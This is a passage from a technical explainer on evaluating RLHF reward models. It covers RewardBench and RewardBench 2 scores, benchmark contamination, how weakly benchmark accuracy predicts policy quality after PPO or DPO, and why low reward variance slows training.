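| Brown (wrong) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Lowest right score minus brown | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Highest right score minus lowest | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Passes first test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes second test | Yes | No | No |

Model B ranks every answer correctly, but it separates red from violet by far more than violet from brown. Training on its scores would push a policy more strongly toward saying "red" every time than away from wrong answers. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change its result, because both gaps would grow by the same factor, so the test works for reward models with very different scales.

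### Scores on RewardBench 2

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The next table shows some of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results. LMUnit, from Contextual AI, is a generative judge that checks answers against a written list of requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are general models used as judges. The others are scalar reward models.

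| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
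| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

All 21 models in the full list score lowest on precise instruction following, and several score closer to 25%, the level of random guessing, than to 60%. Safety and Focus are much easier, and the best models have little room left to improve there. Averages hide large differences between models. For example, Gemini leads in maths by 12 points but trails every other model in the table on Focus.

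Small score differences mean little in domains with few prompts. A five-point difference in precise instruction following amounts to only eight prompts. Ties has about a fifth as many prompts as Focus but counts equally towards the average.

Newer reward models may have changed the order at the top since 2025. The experimental version of the Skywork 8B model scored 86.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of benchmark results, covers 188 models on RewardBench 2 and classifies the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning it can still separate the best models. The paper also appears in the programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *RewardEval*.

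Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts for developing its method, so its averages are not directly comparable with those in the table. Malik and colleagues had judges either pick the best of four answers or rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever score was higher. Separate ratings often produced ties for first place, which earned partial credit.

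### Why high scores on RewardBench mean less now

The original RewardBench is close to saturation, and improvements on it often don't carry over to other tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, but sometimes fell or stayed the same.

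The QRM model with a Gemma 27B backbone still held third place on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025, according to Christian and colleagues, despite its low average across the seven benchmarks that the Skywork team used. ArmoRM and Skywork's 2024 Llama 8B model each held first place on release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Both have lower seven-benchmark averages than the 0.6B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, although they lead it by 5 to 8 points on RewardBench.

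One reason is that the leading models are so similar. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built, directly or indirectly, on the same base model or used very similar training data. The top 20 may therefore represent only a few independent attempts. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

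Estimates of how well benchmarks agree vary widely. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to Zhilin Wang, the same correlation was 0.03 in the Skywork team's data. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. The 17 models scored from 6 to 73 on RewardBench 2, and some were deliberately trained on reversed labels to make them bad. The Skywork comparison included only strong models. Benchmarks therefore agree much more about which reward models are bad than about which good one is best.

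Researchers still report small gains on RewardBench. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 93.6, compared with 93.1 for a Skywork model. Judging by the category scores, that is roughly ten more correct answers out of 2,985.

### When test prompts appear in training data

Scores can also rise because a model was trained on parts of the test. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert searched the first version of the Skywork 80K dataset for prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with RewardBench. His counts add up to 673 matches, including 233 in the mathematics set of 447 pairs.

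The overlap seems to have been accidental. Many of the matches came from a Magpie dataset, in which Llama 3.1 405B generated prompts from an empty chat template. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. The Skywork team released a second version of the dataset without the overlapping prompts. Its reward models scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with the Llama 8B model going from 92.5 to 93.1 and the Gemma 27B model from 93.8 to 94.3, so the overlap had probably not helped them much.

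The Skywork-Reward-V2 team removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched for shorter matches in both prompts and answers, had a language model review them, and found no real contamination. But the team has not released the training data for others to check. Zhilin Wang, the lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, was suspicious of such large gains on every benchmark. He points out that matching words will miss a paraphrased question or a multiple-choice question with its options in a different order.

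Wang devised an indirect test using JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions, which tell the model to repeat the letter of its final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". He removed this instruction and the repeated letters. This change should not affect which answer is correct.

| Skywork reward model | Original | After removal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, experimental version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
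| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, first version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 Llama 8B, second version | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, dropped by about 21 questions and fell behind the standard version. It had apparently learned something specific to the format of these questions. Wang says the test is imperfect and does not prove contamination. The test also gives little reason to doubt the standard Llama 8B model, which leads the RewardBench 2 table, because its drop was the smallest of the five. The objection applies less to RewardBench 2 because its prompts became public only in June 2025, about a month before the Skywork models were released.

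Wang's wider concern is that benchmarks favour developers who keep their training data secret, because others can find overlap with the test data only if the training data is published. He suggests labelling leaderboard entries by how much their developers disclose, and keeping some test data private.

### Scores by size

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models show how scores change with size when the training data stay the same. The last column is the average score on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

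| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Ties only | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 | 70.9 |
| V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 75.2 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 77.8 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 79.3 |
| V2 Llama 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 72.3 |
| V2 Llama 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 77.1 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
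| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 73.8 |

Larger models do better within each family, with the largest gains on Ties. The smallest models can often tell a right answer from a wrong one but are poor at giving equally good answers similar scores.

The 1.7B model has a higher average than INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which is about 40 times its size. The smaller model leads on five of the seven benchmarks, by 3 to 8 points. INF-ORM leads on RewardBench by 5 points and on RewardBench 2 by 8. Which model ranks higher depends on which benchmarks go into the average. If only the two RewardBenches were averaged, INF-ORM would lead, 85.8 to 79.3.

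This comparison can't show that size is unimportant, because the two models also differ in backbone and training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not train a 70B model on their own data, citing the cost of training and the difficulty of deployment. Such a model might have beaten all of theirs. The result is better evidence that their data is valuable.

On RewardBench 2, the 1.7B model is slightly better than INF-ORM at maths and precise instructions but trails it by 8 points on factuality and 37 on Ties, so the average does not show that it could replace INF-ORM for every purpose. On a private test set used by the Skywork team, the 1.7B model agreed with human judgements 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, 75.6% for the 4B model and 81.2% for the Llama 8B model.

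## Does a better benchmark score produce a better policy?

A high benchmark score is a fairly good sign that a reward model will pick good answers in best-of-N sampling, but a much weaker sign that it will train a good policy in RLHF. Very poor reward models produce poor policies, but among reasonably good ones, the highest scorer often doesn't train the best policy.

Best-of-N sampling resembles a benchmark more closely than RLHF does, because the policy never changes.

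### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning only, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven common tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction-following and chat. The team then checked how good each reward model's picks were.

These results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' averages on RewardBench 2. The Factuality domain predicted them best, and the maths domain predicted both mathematics and programming results well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures quite those skills.

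The correlation is so high partly because the reward models ranged from very bad to very good. The team published separate best-of-16 results for the 17 reward models it also used for training. Three of these were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed labels. Among the other 14, the correlation is about 0.66.

The policy was also deliberately weak. With stronger policies, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so many of the 16 answers were right that the reward model's choice mattered less. A developer with a strong policy may therefore gain less from a better reward model than the correlation suggests.

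### Training a policy with 17 reward models

In the training experiment, Malik and colleagues started every PPO run from the same Tulu 3 8B policy and used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. They scored each trained policy by its average on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that the Allen Institute had trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
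|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a Tulu backbone, trained on Tulu data or on Tulu and Skywork data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three with a Tulu backbone and reversed labels | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 |
| Three with a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two with a Tulu backbone, trained on Skywork data only | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

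The last two columns use different sets of tests, so a number in one cannot be compared with a number in the other.

The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores also produced the worst policies. The one that scored 6.1 made the policy much worse, and the one that scored 21.9 did not improve it. But the nine reward models in the first row all trained policies about as good as the DPO version, even though their benchmark scores span 19 points. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Two of the nine had the same listed settings and produced policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3, so most of the differences among the nine policies could be due to chance.

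The experiment may understate how much the nine reward models differ, because the team reported only the best checkpoint from several training runs for each one. If one reward model's policy got worse late in training and another's did not, this method would hide the difference.

### When the reward model and the policy do not match

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at picking from 16 answers. But the policies trained with them were among the worst, barely better than the starting point. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

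"Lineage" here refers only to differences in later training, because the two backbones share an ancestor. Tulu 3 8B is a fine-tuned version of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. When the team trained a reward model from each backbone with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, the Llama version scored 69.4 on the benchmark and the Tulu version about 60. After PPO, the policy trained with the Llama version scored 56.4, while those trained with the Tulu version scored 59.5 and 60.3 in two attempts.

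The cause is unclear. The Llama-based models could clearly judge the starting policy's answers, because that policy wrote the answers for the best-of-16 test. The problem must therefore arise either as the policy changes or from how PPO uses the sizes of the scores. The team used a KL penalty strength of 0.05 for all the models, regardless of how widely their scores were spread. The gap remained when it repeated the Llama runs at 0.0325, but the two values are too close to be a strong test. The models' reward variance on the policy's own answers could also differ.

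A reward model's training prompts can also differ from those used in PPO. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right backbone but mismatched prompts, and the policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Adding the Tulu data to the second model's training, with the other settings unchanged, raised the policy's score from 58.5 to 60.4.

Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar prompts, but these two reward models were also poor at picking the best of 16 answers, where they did worse than a model that scored 10 points lower on RewardBench 2. The two models may simply have been worse judges of what the nine tests measure. Reward models trained on Skywork data score only about 63 on factuality, compared with about 74 for those trained on Tulu data, but they do very well on Focus, which raises their average and hides this weakness.

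The paper recommends copying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than using its published checkpoint. A developer would take the preference data and training settings behind the top model, add preference pairs for the kinds of prompt planned for RLHF, and train a new reward model from their own fine-tuned policy. The new model may well score lower on the benchmark, but these runs suggest it would still train a better policy than the published checkpoint would.

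This advice is only practical if the recipe is public. The 26 million preference pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, are not.

### Policies ranked by human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, has the best evidence on what people think of the resulting policies. Frick, Li and colleagues selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately with each.

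The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users. Each of nine reward models scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. The team trained a separate policy on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

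The next table shows the results alongside each reward model's accuracy on PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The Arena scores have a margin of error of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used | Arena score of the policy | Accuracy on correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 60% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 61% |
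| None (original policy) | 1178 | |
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (2024) | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 61% |

Four reward models clearly improved the policy, and four left it about where it began. The gains were modest, and the largest, 38 points over the original policy, means winning about 55% of votes. Larger reward models did not consistently produce better policies. The 340-billion-parameter model came last, and the 7B InternLM2 model beat the 20B version. Some of the PPE researchers had also built Athene, but voters did not know which policy they were judging.

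Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements would have predicted this order. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's human votes, meaning how often the reward model agreed with an individual voter. Another measure, which used the reward model's choices to rank 20 chatbots and compared that ranking with the one from human votes, had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model can get the overall ranking right while making many mistakes on individual pairs, and DPO trains on individual pairs. Among the correctness tests, mathematics best predicted the results.

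Human-vote accuracy unsurprisingly predicts the final scores, since both are based on Arena votes. When the team adjusted the final scores for length and formatting, human-vote accuracy became a slightly weaker predictor, while the correctness tests predicted the scores as well as before.

### Worst-case scores

PPE divides its human votes into categories such as easy prompts, hard prompts, coding and mathematics. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the policy's Arena score better than its average score did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used scores near the bottom of each model's range.

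Suppose one reward model is 70% accurate in all six categories, and another is 80% accurate in five but only 45% accurate in mathematics. The second has the higher average, 74%, but would label most mathematics pairs incorrectly. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain. Since DPO used a fixed set of answers in this experiment, the policy could not search for weaknesses, and the harm may have come from training on many wrong labels. In PPO, where the policy keeps producing new answers, a weak domain could do more damage.

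These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only nine reward models. The paper's headline correlation, 0.77 between PPE and the final scores, has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, so some of them would have fitted nine results well by luck.

### Reward models from other families

The PPE experiment suggests that a reward model doesn't have to share the policy's lineage. InternLM2 7B improved a Llama policy, and Skywork's Llama-based model did worse than it should have if shared lineage were required. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which trained with a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3, appears to be another counterexample to such a requirement.

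Liu and colleagues test this more directly in an appendix to the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then trained each with reinforcement learning under four Skywork reward models. The policy columns show average scores on four chat benchmarks where a language model judges the answers.

| Reward model | Average on seven reward-model benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
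|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | | 40.2 | 51.2 |

Here, better benchmark scores went with better policies. The four reward models rank in the same order in all three columns. Ranking them by RewardBench alone would have put one pair in the wrong order, because the 2024 Gemma model scores 94.3 on it and the V2 Qwen3 4B model, which produced the better policy, scores 93.4.

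The reward model's quality mattered much more than whether it came from the same model family as the policy. The best reward model for the Qwen policy had a Llama backbone, and the 2024 Llama reward model made the Llama policy worse. None of the four reward models was built from the fine-tuned policies themselves, so even the Llama pairings were mismatched in the sense Malik and colleagues use.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one found a large penalty for mismatch and the other didn't:

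- **Tests.** Malik and colleagues used nine tests covering a range of skills, many with checkable answers. The Skywork team tested only chat. A policy can become more pleasing in conversation while getting worse at mathematics or factual questions.
- **Prompts.** The Skywork team took its training prompts from the same pool of preference data that it used to build the V2 reward models. These models were therefore judging familiar kinds of prompt, which may have made up for the difference in backbone. It also gave them an advantage over the 2024 models.
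- **Reward quality.** The V2 Llama model scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, about 11 points more than any of the reward models in the PPO experiment. Perhaps a good enough reward model can cope with an unfamiliar policy.
- **Training method.** The PPE experiment used DPO, which needs only the order of the scores, and all the answers came from the starting policy. That makes it closer to best-of-N sampling, where the mismatched Llama models did well.

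The Skywork results give one score per combination, with no margin of error, so small differences, such as 49.0 versus 50.2, may not mean much. But the gains of 8 to 12 points with the best reward model are too large to be consistent with a strict rule about lineage. A different lineage is a reason to run a trial before committing to a reward model, especially with PPO.

### Earlier experiments with small or artificial setups

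In 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Hamish Ivison and colleagues had already reported that reward models with different benchmark accuracy scores did similarly well in PPO. Malik and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, cite this result as consistent with the plateau they found.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built an artificial setting in which they could measure true quality exactly. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold evaluator, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 pairs of gold evaluator and proxy. The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct.

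For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

share = (gold score after training on the copy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold evaluator − starting gold score)

If the policy scores 1 before training, 3 after training on the gold evaluator and 2 after training on the copy, the copy's share of the gain is 0.5. The rank correlation between this share and a copy's accuracy on RewardBench data was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and emphasise that copies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, so the policies were freer than usual to exploit the copies' mistakes.

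The same experiments suggest how to design a better benchmark. The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-N sampling, but between excellent and middling answers for PPO, probably because training moves the policy towards answers that rank highly. Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved predictions only slightly, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to at most 0.69. Changing the test prompts weakened the correlation, which fits the later finding about mismatched prompts. Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently help.

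Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if a reward model's score were true quality plus random noise, with both following a normal distribution. The share of any gain in score that is real would then be:

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

In this simple model, 75% accuracy means half of any gain is real, and 90% accuracy means about nine tenths is. But some reward models did not fit the prediction. With one gold evaluator, true quality hardly fell as best-of-N sampling selected harder for high scores, but with another, it clearly fell for nearly all the copies, including some with similar accuracy. A real reward model's mistakes are not purely random, and its accuracy does not show whether they follow a pattern that a policy can exploit.

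In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models tended to produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 policies, all with under a billion parameters, to answer factual questions, using separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping their training at different points.

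This is weak evidence against judging modern reward models by their accuracy. The most accurate ones in the study were right only about 70% to 77% of the time. Other reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, scored the finished policies, and they made nearly as many mistakes as the best reward models being tested. The study also used only one dataset, with 3,853 training questions. It does show that the most accurate reward model does not necessarily produce the best policy, and later work with larger models supports this more limited conclusion.

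### Results from 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and ran each combination three times. They trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, and used ArmoRM as the gold evaluator.

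Accuracy poorly predicted how much the policies improved. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was sometimes negative. The team found similar trends when it measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used other prompts or another gold evaluator, or had a GPT model judge the policies. These correlations are lower than those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their reward models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, while these 13 came from different developers and differed in many ways.

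Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy is a flawed measure partly because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt score 3 on average, and the reward model gives a good answer 1 and a bad answer 2. This ranking counts as a mistake on a benchmark, but training still teaches the policy to avoid the bad answer, because it makes answers with below-average scores less likely. If the bad answer had scored 4, training would have made it more likely.

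Their alternative, harm-aware accuracy, does not count a mistake if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. It has to be recalculated for each policy, so a leaderboard could not list a single score for each reward model.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same Qwen3-8B policy in the same way.

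| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Agreement with human votes in PPE | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct RewardBench 2 verdicts with unsound reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Policy during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The policy's reward rose steadily under both judges, but its results on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following collapsed under RRM-32B. No difference in the judges' accuracy predicted this, but their written reasons did differ. Gemini 3 Pro compared those reasons with reference explanations and rated RRM-32B as more often reaching the right verdict for a poor reason. In the paper's illustration, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained by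 that judge could learn to add bullet points without making its replies any kinder.

Comparing two judges is not enough to establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues also trained judges with rewards for both sound reasoning and correct verdicts. These produced better policies than judges rewarded for verdicts alone, which supports their explanation, but the judges rewarded for reasoning were also slightly more accurate on most of the tests.

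*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, shows how much the measured agreement between benchmark and policy results depends on the statistic used. Its ranking of reward models scored 0.93 out of 1 against their ranking after PPO on NDCG, a common measure of ranking quality, but the ordinary rank correlation was only 0.37. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking and can be high even when the ranking is poor. A rival benchmark with a rank correlation of just 0.03 still had an NDCG of 0.66. A claim that a benchmark predicts RLHF results therefore means little unless it includes the type of correlation and the number and range of reward models.

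### What a benchmark can rule out

Benchmarks remain useful because they are quick to run. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical 8B reward model, far less than training a policy. Among Malik and colleagues' matched reward models, those that scored 42 or lower produced clearly worse policies, and those that scored about 50 or higher were good enough to match DPO. The cut-off would probably differ for another policy or another set of tests, but a developer can safely reject a reward model that scores near or below random guessing.

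Shang and colleagues use "regret" to mean the percentage of the best available improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy. In the 17 PPO runs, the top scorer on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5, while the best reward model raised it to 60.7, so regret is 94%. Among only the nine matched reward models, regret falls to 14%, which may be no more than chance. For best-of-16 sampling it is zero, because the top scorer was also the best at picking answers.

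Large differences across several benchmarks deserve more weight than a lead on one. Skywork's V2 Llama model scored 17 points higher than its 2024 Llama model on average over seven benchmarks, and it produced a better policy from both starting points. But Wang and colleagues found in NVIDIA's own training runs that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better RLHF results, and Lai and colleagues could not tell from a difference of less than a point which policy would collapse. Once benchmarks have narrowed the options to a few reward models, choosing among them requires short training runs with the actual policy and prompts, and tests of the resulting policy that do not use the reward model's own scores.

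## Why can an accurate reward model teach slowly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if it gives almost equal scores to the answers that the policy actually writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved this, and also that a much less accurate reward model can improve the same policy faster.

### Order and distance

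The argument assumes that every answer has a true reward r*, which stands for what people really prefer. For a prompt x and a reward model r, the two quantities are:

accuracy = share of answer pairs (y, y′) for which r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − m(x))² over the policy's answers y

where m(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Accuracy uses only the sign of each difference, so it depends on order alone. Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy, so it depends on distance. It also depends on the policy, because answers that the policy almost never writes hardly count.

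Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them.

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.20 |

Model B puts the top two answers in the wrong order, but its variance is about 3,000 times higher.

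### From small variance to slow training

Methods such as PPO and GRPO repeatedly estimate the gradient, the change to the policy's parameters that would raise the average score fastest. For one prompt it has this form:

gradient = average of (r(x, y) − m(x)) × (direction that makes y more likely)

If every score is close to the average, every weight in this sum is close to zero. The policy then barely changes, even if all its answers are bad.

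In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had already proved that the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward variance. They found the problem in practice with GPT-2 and T5, two older language models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had poor rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning hardly improved those rewards. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short round of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

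A small gradient at the start would matter less if it could grow quickly. The first theorem of the 2025 paper rules this out. The time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward on any prompt satisfies:

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is an average over the training prompts, measured on the starting policy. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward. If the variance falls by a factor of eight, the minimum time doubles.

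In the three-answer example, Model A's minimum time is about 14 times longer than Model B's. The theorem gives only a minimum for each, and B could take far longer than its minimum, so this does not prove that B is faster. But the example is small enough to work out directly. With one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, the true reward at first rises about 60 times faster under B, mainly because B pushes the policy hard away from Answer 1. Given unlimited time, A gives the better result, because its policy ends up always writing Answer 3, while B's ends up always writing Answer 2, which is slightly worse.

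### Two further theorems

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a given gain in true reward can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model and come quickly with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores one excellent answer far above everything else and gets the other comparisons wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the policy still learns to write the excellent answer. How long this takes depends on how likely the policy was to write that answer at the start.

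A more general version of the theorem applies to almost any two levels of accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't slow learning in itself, but it doesn't determine how fast the policy improves either.

According to the third theorem, the best reward model can differ from policy to policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never writes the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer and almost never writes the first, even if both policies start with the same average quality. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score therefore cannot show which one is best for a particular policy.

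Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, which fits the closer match between benchmark scores and best-of-N results.

### Experiments with different variances

Razin and colleagues used policies of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. In the first set of experiments, the main policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, after supervised fine-tuning. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, varying how many prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's original ones. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order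 but almost removes the gaps between their scores on that half.

To compare the models fairly, the team standardised each model's scores across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Each variance in the next table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total score variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't use.

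| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

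The team then trained the policy with RLOO on 8,284 other prompts, three times for each reward model. The shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For about the first pass through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This lead was larger in another experiment with a 1B policy, where the learned models had variances of 0.69 to 0.76 and ArmoRM had 0.32. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

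The shrunken model is an artificial case, since it effectively removes half the training prompts. The unaltered ArmoRM is better evidence, because it shows that a reward model people use can have low variance and produce worse results than a less accurate one for a while. The five learned models are weaker evidence about variance, because their variance and their accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so either could explain why some of them worked better.

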